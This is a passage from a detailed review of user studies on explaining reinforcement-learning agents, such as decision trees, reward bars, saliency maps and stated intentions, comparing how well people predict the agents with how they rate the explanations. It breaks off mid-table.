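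The score doesn't reward people for judging their own accuracy well. If someone has a 60% chance of being right, their answer adds 0.2 times their confidence to the score on average (0.6 times their confidence minus 0.4 times their confidence). "Extremely confident" therefore adds 0.20 and "moderately confident" only 0.12, so overstating their confidence raises their expected score. The participants probably weren't trying to exploit this, since the article mentions only a flat payment. But a format that merely made people feel surer would raise the score of anyone who was right more often than wrong. The article also reports the unweighted number of correct answers, which avoids this problem.

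### What people predicted and what they preferred

The results section of the article reports these significant differences between formats:

| Formats compared | Prediction | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and simplified text | Tree better: 1.26 more correct answers out of four, score 2.52 higher | Simplified text higher on perceived usefulness |
| Tree and basic text | Tree better: 1.14 more correct answers | None |
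| Program and simplified text | Program better: score 1.41 higher | Simplified text higher on perceived usefulness, ease of use and intention to use |
| Tree and program | None | Tree higher on ease of use |
| Program and basic text | None | Basic text higher on ease of use |

The advantage of 1.26 correct answers is large on a four-question test where random guessing would get 0.8 right. This figure adjusts for how many questions people got right before they saw an explanation. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.374, so the plausible range is about 0.5 to 2 correct answers.

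People who had the program gained more on the prediction score than people who had the simplified text, although one participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first choice. The reported advantage is for the confidence-weighted score, not the plain count, so some of it may come from shifts in confidence.

### How wide is the trade-off?

According to the article's abstract, participants perceived language-based explanations as significantly more usable, but the detailed results are narrower. The tree and both texts scored higher than the program on ease of use, but the researchers report no difference between the tree and the simplified text in ease of use or intention to use. The contrast between tree and text therefore depends on perceived usefulness, which was scored from only three of the survey's statements.

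It also applies only to the simplified text. People predicted worse with the basic text than with the tree, and the article reports no rating on which the basic text did better. The study therefore found no disadvantage to replacing a paragraph like that with a tree.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than the evidence for the difference in performance. The gap in perceived usefulness between simplified text and tree is about 2.3 times its standard error, or a p-value of about 0.02, while the gap in correct answers is about 3.4 times its standard error. Four formats give six pairs, and five ratings of each pair give thirty comparisons, so a single result at 0.02 could well be due to chance. The researchers ran overall tests before comparing pairs, which gives some protection. Their discussion gives p < 0.001 for the finding that people thought the texts more useful, but that figure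 matches the comparison with the program, and the comparison with the tree had p < 0.05.

The size of the preference is also hard to judge. The estimates for perceived usefulness are 29.1 points over the tree and 47.6 over the program, but these are not points on the questionnaire. The researchers first applied a Box–Cox transformation, which raises each rating to some power to bring the distribution closer to a bell curve, and the article doesn't give the power. Suppose the power is 2 and three answers on a five-point scale add up to 10 out of 15. The formula turns 10 into (10² − 1)/2, or 49.5. Adding 29.1 gives 78.6, which corresponds to a rating of about 12.6. From a rating of 5, the same increase leads to about 9.1. The gap could therefore be about two and a half points or four, depending on the starting rating, and a different power would change both figures.

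Tambwekar defines preference as people's ratings of the agent, and treats it as an indirect measure of adoption, assuming people are more likely to adopt what they rate highly. No participant saw two formats and chose between them, so the trade-off is a difference between group averages, and the people who rated the tree poorly may have been the ones it failed to help.

People's ratings and prediction scores conflict most clearly when the program is compared with the simplified text. People rated the program less favorably on three of the five ratings, but their main prediction score improved more with it.

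### Who benefited from the tree

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. Compared with the texts, the tree and the program worked better among participants with more experience. Experience also reduced the texts' advantage over the program in perceived usefulness, ease of use and attitude, so preference and performance both shifted toward the program.

The effect on prediction may be large enough to change how one reads the main result. The researchers report how much the tree's lead shrank among people with little computing experience, partly in the article and partly in the 2021 appendix. In regressions of this kind, the headline estimate often describes one reference group instead of the whole sample. If the reference group here was the people with more experience, one can find the lead for everyone else by simple addition:

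| Comparison | Reported lead | Change for people with little experience | Lead for those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text, correct answers | 1.26 | −1.01 | 0.25 |
| Tree over basic text, correct answers | 1.14 | −1.04 | 0.09 |
| Tree over simplified text, score | 2.52 | −2.16 | 0.36 |
| Program over simplified text, score | 1.41 | −1.44 | −0.02 |

On this reading, the tree hardly helped the inexperienced majority, and the headline result applies to about a fifth of the sample. If 1.26 is instead an average over all participants, the tree still gave inexperienced participants an advantage of about one answer.

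It is unclear from the article which reading is right, but the standard error supports the first. The reported error is 0.374. With about 58 people per format, the error on a difference in average correct answers could reach 0.37 only if half of each group got all four questions right and the other half got none. A comparison based mainly on the 11 or 12 experienced people per format would have an error of about that size with an ordinary spread of scores.

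Another measure, correct answers weighted by confidence, points the other way. The tree led the simplified text by 0.57 on this measure, and the 2021 appendix describes experience as increasing that lead by 0.34. That wording suggests that even the least experienced people did better with the tree. The researchers keep the data confidential, so outsiders can't easily recompute the estimates. It seems fairly safe to conclude that experienced people gained more from the tree, but how much anyone else gained is uncertain. That uncertainty matters a great deal if the explanation is meant for passengers.

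The measure of experience was also crude. Participants rated themselves on a four-point scale from "very inexperienced" to "very experienced", and the researchers suggest using a short competency quiz instead. They found no significant effect of self-reported learning style. Self-described visual learners did not do measurably better with the tree, although one participant gave being a visual learner as a reason for ignoring the text.

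### The crash video and the missing effect on trust

People whose opening video showed the car reaching the finish line had a better attitude towards the agent than people who saw it crash. The video had no significant effect on perceived usefulness, ease of use, intention to use or the prediction score. Seeing a crash apparently made people like the agent less without making its policy harder to learn. By contrast, Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which people who first saw an agent fail later made less accurate decisions. The explanations in that study covered single moves rather than a whole policy, which might account for the difference.

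It is unclear whether the crash reduced trust. The 2023 version of the paper lists trust among the ratings that the video didn't affect. In the 2024 article, the researchers write that success appeared extremely important for trust in one analysis, but they draw no firm conclusion because the data didn't meet that analysis's assumptions.

They found no significant effect of format on trust. They suggest that participants may not have felt that anything was at stake because they were watching a simulation. The result could also be a good sign, since all the participants were judging the same policy and had no good reason to trust it more when it was shown as a tree than as a paragraph. A format that raised trust without changing the policy would be cause for concern. Still, a non-significant result in groups of about 58 doesn't establish that participants trusted the policy equally in every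 format.

### Weak points in the design and the statistics

Participants answered the same four questions twice, so some improvement might come from seeing the clips again. The formats can still be compared with each other, since everyone had the same second chance. But every group had an explanation in the second round, so the experiment can't show whether the simplified text helped people a little, did nothing or confused them. The tree's lead over the text could be due to the tree being good, the text being bad or both.

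Four clips are also a small sample of driving. The researchers chose them to cover different kinds of behaviour, such as overtaking on the left or slowing down to change lanes, but the policy has eight endings. The tree's lead of 1.26 answers could come largely from one or two clips that happened to suit it. Repeating the study with new clips would test this with little extra work.

Participants also spent only about 20 minutes in total on the car, the explanation and the questionnaire. With practice, people may find an unfamiliar diagram easier and more pleasant to use, and they may tire of a text that seemed friendly at first after repeated readings. Tambwekar and Gombolay propose a study lasting several days, in which people would work with the agent on increasingly difficult tasks.

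In one of the article's tables, a column of test results is probably reversed, and the dissertation reprints it unchanged. Most of the comparisons come from linear regressions, whose p-values are most reliable when the errors follow a bell curve. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, in which a p-value below 0.05 indicates a departure from the curve. According to the table, seven of the nine measures failed the check, including perceived usefulness and correct answers, while intention to use and trust passed. But the researchers write that trust failed, and they used alternative tests for both trust and intention to use. The 2021 appendix also gives a p-value of 0.0819 for correct answers, which is a pass. Even if the column is right, the prediction result would probably hold, because a regression with 231 people is still reliable when the errors depart somewhat from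 a bell curve.

The article calls the alternative test a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of measurements, such as two ratings by the same person. But each participant rated only one format, so there were no pairs. The researchers may have used the similarly named rank-sum test, which suits separate groups, and written down the wrong name. If not, the analyses of trust and intention to use should be redone.

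### Why format matters when the content is the same

Tambwekar and Gombolay based their choice of formats on work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues about explanations that help people find and correct a system's faults. Kulesza's group calls an explanation sound if what it says about the system is true, and complete if it covers everything the system does. Designers have to balance both against comprehensibility, because a sound and complete explanation may be too much to take in. Tambwekar and Gombolay regard all four of their formats as perfectly sound and complete, so of the three properties only comprehensibility varies.

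This is probably right for the tree, the program and the basic text, since one can derive each mechanically from the others. It is a little less certain for the simplified text, because the researchers rephrased and simplified details by hand. They could have checked by asking someone to reconstruct the tree from the simplified text alone.

Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon offered a general account of such differences in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can derive everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if the reader can also derive it with about as little effort. Diagrams often reduce the effort of searching by placing items that a reader uses together next to each other.

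To find the car's action in one situation, someone using the tree reads three questions and one action, which is four of the fifteen items, and follows the lines from each item to the next. A paragraph contains the same fifteen items in a row. If it always deals with the "yes" answer first, the actions are the fourth, fifth, seventh, eighth, eleventh, twelfth, fourteenth and fifteenth items. Someone who reads from the start until they reach the right action would read 9.5 items on average, more than twice as many as with the tree. They also have to work out which question each "otherwise" belongs to, and remember earlier answers while reading about situations that don't apply.

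The participants had to predict short sequences of actions, which multiplied the number of items they had to process. If a clip required three separate decisions, they would process 12 items with the tree and 28 or 29 with the paragraph.

This account fits some of the results better than others. A program's indentation lets readers skip a whole block, much as a tree lets them ignore a branch, and people did gain more from the program than from the simplified text. But the simplified text was indented too, and it trailed the tree by about as much as the basic text did. Perhaps its wording cancelled out the benefit. One participant complained that it had separate statements for left and right when "some of the sentences could have been combined". The researchers don't report how long people spent reading each format, so the reading-effort account is plausible, but this experiment didn't test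 it.

The same account suggests why people might rate the simplified text highly anyway. Reading a few easy sentences once takes little effort and leaves a general impression of how the car drives. The drawback appears only when someone tries to look up a particular decision, which a person relying on the general impression never does. One participant wrote that the simplified text "really helped" by showing how the car would interact with the world around it, a benefit that a general impression can provide. A participant who had the tree said, more specifically, that it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most in the decisions. Tambwekar and colleagues confirm that the closest car was the most important factor.

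Even with a tree, the reader has to match a moving scene to the tree's questions. Another participant, who struggled with the tree, wanted "animated instructions on the original video to show the rules". Highlighting the path through the tree as the car drives would remove most of the searching and might make the format more popular. It would also reveal the car's action, so researchers would have to turn the highlighting off during prediction tests.

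## Tests of whether people can predict an agent or name its goal

The driving experiment varied the format of the explanation but not its content. Most other experiments compare explanations that contain different information, and in some of them people name an agent's goal instead of predicting its next action.

### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them. One agent earned a point for each dot, another earned a point for each energy pill and each blue ghost, and a third earned half a point for each step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each step, so training pushed it to get caught as fast as possible.

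The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each of them four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map, which is a picture of the screen that highlights the parts with the most influence on the next action

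Participants answered four goal-prediction questions with each kind of explanation, choosing from four goals, so random guessing would score 25%. After each set of questions, they rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well the explanation helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Confidence (1–5) | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
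| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly worked. By guessing, about 5 people in 100 would get at least three of the four questions right. With the video, 44 did, compared with 5 to 9 for each of the other methods. Nobody got more than 9 of the 16 questions right overall.

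The reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because people could identify the goal with negative rewards from a minus sign. They named that goal correctly 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time. The next-action sentence also had one good result, 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive. But people chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers with this method, so they would have got many of those questions right regardless of the sentence. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots.

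With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that these maps help only when the person and the network agree on what matters for a given goal. For example, a highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is chasing the ghost or fleeing from it.

The video may have done best because a goal is easier to see in several seconds of behaviour than in a single move. But the experiment can't show whether video is a better format than text, because the four methods also differ in content, and no participant read a description of the behaviour shown in the video.

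The video had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, but ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of the other explanations. People rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, although it led to little more than half as many correct answers and barely beat guessing. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings on all three questions. A developer who could not use the video and chose by ratings would therefore have picked the next-action sentence over the more accurate reward forecast.

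Towers and colleagues also report that individuals' ratings did not correlate with their accuracy. But four questions are too few to measure how accurate one person is with one method, so the correlation would look weak even if people judged their own understanding well. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get at most one right about 31% of the time.

### Confident and wrong

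Participants also rated their confidence in each of the 1,600 answers. They were confident or very confident in 859, and 62% of those were wrong.

With the video, the answers people were more confident in were still more likely to be right. They were right in 31% of their unconfident answers, 49% of the neutral ones, 56% of the confident ones and 60% of the very confident ones. (They felt very unconfident about only five answers, too few to interpret.) With the next-action sentence, people were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those were right. Of the 48 answers in which they were very confident, 21% were right. Accuracy with this method was about 29% at each of the three middle levels of confidence, so it is safer to say that confidence did not predict accuracy than to say, as Towers and colleagues do, that accuracy fell as confidence rose.

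A label such as "confident" doesn't correspond to an exact probability, so people can disagree about how accurate a confident person should be, but that accuracy should be higher than chance.

The researchers list several weaknesses of their survey. Some participants wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. Each part began with comprehension questions but had no attention checks later, so people could have clicked through quickly. Next time, the researchers would also ask more questions about each method, perhaps by showing each person fewer methods. Confusion and haste probably lowered participants' accuracy but don't explain their confidence very well, since a confused person ought to feel unsure.

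The choice of participants may matter more. Towers and colleagues want explanations that help developers debug agents, but they tested them on members of the public. The reward forecast was the most technical of the four methods, and someone who designs reward functions for a living would probably find it easier and more useful than these participants did.

### A preferred explanation that didn't improve prediction

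In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that takes part in group conversations. At each turn, the robot decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make, such as a question or an acknowledgement. The researchers built two versions of this decision process. In the flat version, a network chooses the addressee and the kind of remark together. In the hierarchical version, it decides in stages whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond to one, and then which kind of remark to make.

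The researchers fitted surrogate decision trees to the network's choices and had a language model turn the path through the trees into a short explanation of each decision. One explanation was that the robot addressed both people because it had done so a little earlier and because one of them had been getting a lot of attention.

Twenty people watched clips of the robot talking with two others. For four of the clips, they first predicted the robot's decision without any explanation. They then saw a flat and a hierarchical explanation side by side and chose the one that better matched the robot's behaviour. People chose the hierarchical explanation in 45 of the 80 cases, the flat one in 23, both in 7 and neither in 5. The preference for the hierarchical explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

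For four other clips, people made their predictions using an explanation from which the researchers had removed the answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly among hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation.

Ratings of the separate explanations hardly differed either. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, hierarchical explanations averaged 3.59 and flat ones 3.34, and on the researchers' own questions the averages were 4.28 and 4.18. Neither difference was significant. The paper's abstract says that people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful for understanding the robot, but the study established only that people preferred them in a direct comparison.

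The study found no gain in prediction, but it was so small that this result is hard to interpret. Each person made two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind. A difference between the two kinds would have had to be roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. People also made their unaided predictions on different clips, so the explanations could have helped without raising accuracy if the clips shown with them were harder.

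The task may also have been too difficult for any explanation to help much. Nigro and colleagues note that several remarks can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation, and that participants had little time to learn the robot's habits. Even their best model matched the recorded behaviour only 64% of the time on the shopping-mall conversations that inspired the clips.

The explanations may be partly responsible. In one of the paper's examples, the path through the hierarchical trees contains 19 tests. The researchers instructed the language model to mention at most two features to keep the text clear, but this leaves out most of what a reader would need to predict the next decision.

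### Better answers and lukewarm ratings

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They studied teams of agents, such as robots that fight fires and rescue victims, in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The team's supervisor needs to know which robots do which tasks and in what order.

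Their summary starts from a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means the first must come before the second. Tasks with no path of arrows between them can happen in either order. For the user study, they turned each diagram into a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules, and showed the three most common plans. The alternative was a set of flowcharts, one per agent, with that agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

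Separate flowcharts for each robot can mislead people about what the robots do together. Suppose robot A fights the fire while robot B rescues a victim in 40% of runs, they swap jobs in 30%, and both rescue victims in 30%. Robot A then rescues a victim in 60% of runs and B does so in 70%, so the highlighted paths would suggest that both usually rescue victims, even though A fights the fire in the most common plan.

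Twenty people answered six questions with the new summary and six with the flowcharts. They got an average of 4.25 right with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. They also rated both summaries on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. The new summary scored significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and because the seven ratings were tested separately, this result could be due to chance.

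The researchers told participants how many questions they had answered correctly before asking for the ratings. Participants therefore had evidence that they had done better with one summary, but it barely affected how they rated it. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people were more used to flowcharts.

In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions such as "When do these agents do this task?" The new explanations listed both the conditions a task requires and those it might require, while the alternative listed only definite conditions. This time people answered all three types of question better with the new explanations, and all seven ratings were higher too. Accuracy rose by more than two standard deviations for each type of question, compared with about one in the first study. Perhaps people give higher ratings only when one explanation is much more useful than the other.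 Two small studies can't establish this, but it would be easy to test by varying how much information an explanation leaves out.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft

Researchers found such mismatches well before these studies. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and colleagues tested causal explanations for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method uses a hand-drawn graph of how the agent's actions affect things such as the number of its buildings and the enemy units it destroys. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. When a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the explanation is that supply depots are more desirable at that moment because they lead to more destroyed units and buildings.

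The researchers divided 120 people into four groups. One group only watched the game, one got a simpler explanation that named the variables an action would probably increase, and two got causal explanations at different levels of detail. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight clips. A right answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

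People who only watched averaged 8.53, hardly more than that. The group with the simpler explanation averaged 8.97, and the group with the less detailed causal explanation averaged 10.90, significantly more than either. The average with the more detailed causal explanation was 10.20, not significantly lower than with the less detailed one.

People rated the causal explanation higher than the simpler one for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. They did not rate their understanding of the agent significantly higher, even though they could predict it better. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that trust did not improve significantly either. Madumal and colleagues had expected a better understanding of the agent to promote trust, but understanding an agent can also reveal its weaknesses.

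### Reward bars, behaviour summaries and saliency maps

A different approach is to explain an agent through the rewards it expects. Many agents choose actions by estimating a value Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. Reward decomposition splits this number by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the invented car predicts 9 points for speed and −2 for crash risk if it moves left, and 4 points for speed and 0 for crash risk if it slows down. The totals are 7 and 4, so it moves left. A bar chart of the four parts shows that the gain in speed outweighs the added crash risk, which the totals alone don't show. The agent learns the separate parts during training and adds them up to choose each action, so the bars show the values it used to decide.

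In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues compared reward bars with saliency maps. They showed 124 participants one, both or neither, and scored how well each person understood the agent. Participants who saw reward bars scored significantly higher. Saliency maps had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the bars in two larger experiments, using a highway simulation with 127 people and Pac-Man with 159. They gave their agents different priorities. For instance, a driver called "Fast and Furious" earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two rewards mattered more to the agent, or whether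 it was indifferent.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments, but in the highway experiment, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the bars led to much better answers, yet people who saw them gave the same average ratings, about 5.4 out of 7, as people who saw only well-chosen video clips.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. To answer "Does the agent care more about speed or changing lanes?", participants had to do little more than compare the heights of two bars. The result shows that people can read the chart, but not that the chart would help them predict a lane change.

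The well-chosen clips came from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent's behaviour using the moments when its choice of action matters most. For example, a moment goes into the summary if the best action has a value of 7 and the next best has a value of −20, but not if the next best has a value of 6.8, because the agent could then take either. The version used with Pac-Man also skips moments that are too similar to ones already chosen.

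*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding saliency maps makes these summaries work better. 133 people watched videos of three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The videos showed either important moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without green highlighting of what influenced the agent. People then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining a point for each right object and losing one for each wrong one.

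| Video | Average score without saliency map | Average score with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Summaries of important moments led to significantly better scores, and people were significantly more satisfied with them, so both usefulness and usability improved. The summaries also helped people choose the better of two agents, at least when there was no saliency map.

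The saliency maps did not significantly improve any of the main results, and they may have made results worse when shown with randomly chosen moments. In that case, the researchers ran a one-sided test for improvement only and got a p-value of 0.965. The same test for a decline would have given about 0.035.

Huber and colleagues suggest this was partly because the highlighting moved, which made it hard to follow. Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned it, and some people who used it misinterpreted it. In pilot studies, people thought that an agent with widely spread attention was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. More encouragingly, people who saw saliency maps with important moments wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies, with a p-value of 0.088, very close to what Anderson and colleagues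 had found.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Tobias Huber and colleagues trained a network to redraw a Pac-Man screen with the fewest changes that would make the agent take a different action. People moved a slider to blend the original screen into the altered one. If adding a ghost to the corridor makes the agent turn around, the viewer can infer that the agent avoids ghosts.

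The study compared three groups: one saw ordinary game screens with the agent's actions, one also saw counterfactual images from the new method, and one saw counterfactual images from an older method. Participants scored one point for each of three agents if they identified the object it prioritized most. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactual images, 1.18 with the older images and 1.65 with the new ones. The new images doubled the score compared with no counterfactual images, but people who saw them still misjudged almost half of the agents.

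Better understanding did not help people choose the right agent for a given aim, such as scoring many points or surviving for a long time. The people shown the new images understood the agents best, but they were less satisfied than people who received no explanation. The researchers report that this group was not significantly more satisfied, but their test again looked only for an increase. The p-value was 0.996, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.004.

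The participants had some grounds for complaint, because the altered screens made the Pac-Man agents take the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. Many of the images therefore misrepresented how the agents behave. Participants also had to study an extra picture for every screen and work out what had changed.

The gain in understanding may be a little inflated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who ignored the images, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. This removed 7 people from the group with the new images and none from the group without images. The remaining 23 may have been more careful than the people they were compared with.

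In both this study and the one by Septon's group, some explanations clearly improved performance, but the ratings did not show it. Towers and colleagues describe both studies as agreeing with their own finding that people perform poorly despite high confidence, which seems too pessimistic.

These results make papers that rely mostly on ratings hard to interpret. PolicyExplainer (2021) is a visual interface that lets people ask an agent why it took an action, why it didn't take another and when it would take a given one. Its designers argued, based largely on what people said about it, that it promoted trust and understanding better than written explanations. They may well be right, but ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

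### The illusion of explanatory depth

One explanation for why people feel sure of answers that are no better than guesses is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work. The effect was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films. People who can see and name the parts of a device apparently assume they also know how the parts work together.

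In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. They gave people without technical training local explanations, which showed how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and left them to form their own idea of the whole model. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

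An agent's policy seems likely to produce this illusion. A reader who understands the sentence "Ms. Pac-Man will move left" could easily think they understand the agent, and would notice the mistake only when trying to explain the move's purpose.

However, Towers and colleagues did not test for the illusion. It is a drop in self-rated understanding after people try to use what they know, so measuring it requires ratings before and after the attempt. Their participants rated their understanding only once, after answering the questions. By then the illusion should already have weakened, so the high ratings of the next-action sentence suggest either that the illusion is very persistent or that something else explains them. The illusion could have persisted because participants never learned how many questions they had got right.

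The result could also have simpler causes. People tend to be overconfident in many difficult tasks, including ones that involve no explanations. Some participants may have rated how clear the sentence was rather than, as asked, how well it had helped them understand the goal. An average of 3.50 on a five-point scale is also only half a point above the middle, where people who don't care tend to place their answers.

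The other studies don't fit the illusion very well. It would lead people to overrate explanations that give them a shallow understanding, but it doesn't explain why they would be unimpressed by explanations that help. Boggess's participants knew their scores and still rated the two summaries about the same. Familiarity and effort seem more likely reasons, since an explanation can look strange or be tiring to read whether or not it improves people's predictions.

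Researchers could easily test for the illusion directly by asking people how well they understand the agent right after the explanation, having them predict its behaviour, and then asking again. If ratings of the next-action sentence fell sharply while ratings of the video held steady, the illusion would explain the first ratings well. The second ratings might also be a better guide to which explanation is useful.

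## Experiments in which people work with the agent or rely on it

In a prediction test, the video stops while participants study the explanation and choose an answer, but people who work with an agent rarely get such a pause. They fall behind on their own part of the job while they read or listen, and information that comes too late to change their next move doesn't help them.

Reading an explanation can take more time than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation takes three seconds to read and can save the reader a wasted ten-second trip. A beginner who would otherwise make that trip half of the time saves five seconds on average, for a net gain of two seconds. An expert who would make it only one time in ten saves one second on average, for a net loss of two seconds. Both might understand the explanation perfectly and do equally well in a prediction test.

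### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and a robot had to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could collect wood and stone and make tools but couldn't build, so it left materials in a chest for its partner.

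The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as two small decision trees. One tree estimated what the human was doing, and the other used that estimate to choose the robot's action. Participants saw no explanation, a status phrase that gave only the leaf the robot had reached in its tree (such as "Chop Birch Wood"), or the trees with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about how the robot made decisions, such as whether it took account of the wood in the chest. Others were about the future, such as what the robot would do next or what would make it mine cobblestone.

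In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot three times, once under each condition. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the policy was the same each time. The researchers then divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" by how fast they had built the house alone. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

| Compared with no explanation | Status phrase | Decision tree |
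|---|---|---|
| Understanding the robot's decisions (watching) | Better | Better |
| Predicting the robot (watching) | No significant difference | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant difference |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both explanations combined) | Slower (both explanations combined) |
| Ratings of the robot and the team | Closer to the robot | Closer to the robot, better teammate, better working alliance, more intelligent |

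The tree was the only explanation that significantly improved prediction, but it didn't help people build faster. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the tree. Seeing the robot's guess about what they were doing, as well as its own decision, slowed experts further. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected roughly what the robot would do, so what they learned from the explanation didn't make up for the attention it took.

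Novices and experts gave similar ratings, and the researchers combined them. People rated the robot with the tree above the robot with no explanation on four scales, although the tree had not made either group measurably faster. In the driving experiment, by contrast, the tree helped people predict the car, but they thought the simplified text was more useful. People's preference between trees and text doesn't seem to be fixed. In Minecraft they may have taken the tree as a sign of a capable, open partner, while in the driving study they had to work through it to answer questions.

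Some of these results are weakly supported. The researchers chose the dividing line between novices and experts after finding two clusters in the building times, and each group was small. Trust differed significantly only among the 15 people who saw the robot's decisions without its guesses about them, although the researchers write that all users found the robot with the tree more trustworthy. Self-reported workload did not differ between conditions, so there is no direct evidence that the tree overloaded anyone.

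### Reading the tree between rounds

If attention is the problem, people should benefit more from a tree they can study while the game is stopped. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) later gave people that chance in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. Each of 50 people played four rounds with an agent in each of two kitchens.

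In three of the five groups, the agent followed the same learned decision tree throughout, unless the participant changed it. One of these groups never saw the tree, another saw it after each round, and the third could also edit it by adding or removing questions, changing the actions and adjusting how likely each action was. In the fourth group, the agent retrained itself for up to five minutes between rounds and then displayed its tree. The fifth group's agent used a neural network.

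People who saw the fixed tree did no better than people who played with the same policy without seeing the tree. Competition for attention during play can't explain this result. A more likely reason is that the tree contained little that anyone could use. After the researchers removed its redundant branches, it had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. Each leaf listed probabilities for the actions instead of a single action, so a person could memorise the whole tree and still not know what the agent would do next. With only ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

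Editing did help in the larger kitchen, where players could choose whether to cooperate. Editors' best scores were significantly higher than those of people who could only look at the tree. Their scores also rose significantly over the four rounds, and people familiar with decision trees improved more. Understanding a teammate's habits is more valuable to someone who can change them, because an editor who sees that the agent never passes tomatoes can fix the problem instead of working around it.

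Ratings mostly followed performance in this experiment. In the larger kitchen, people who could edit the tree and people who played with the neural network both viewed the agent more positively than people who played with the hidden tree. In the smaller kitchen, ratings did not differ significantly, even though the neural network scored significantly higher than every version of the tree. Opinions of the editing interface varied widely, with an average usability score of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

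### Stated intentions that the agent drops

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied explanations given during play, again in Overcooked. Their agent learned a two-level policy in which a manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker carries out the movements. The researchers turned the manager's choices into short messages such as "I'm going to" followed by the subtask.

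In a pilot with eight students, a constant stream of these messages was overwhelming, so the researchers limited them to moments that seemed important for coordination, such as when the two players were about to block each other or when the agent switched subtasks. They also kept messages at least six seconds apart. In the main experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second sessions. Some read the messages at the bottom of the screen, others heard them in a computer voice, and the rest received no messages.

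| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
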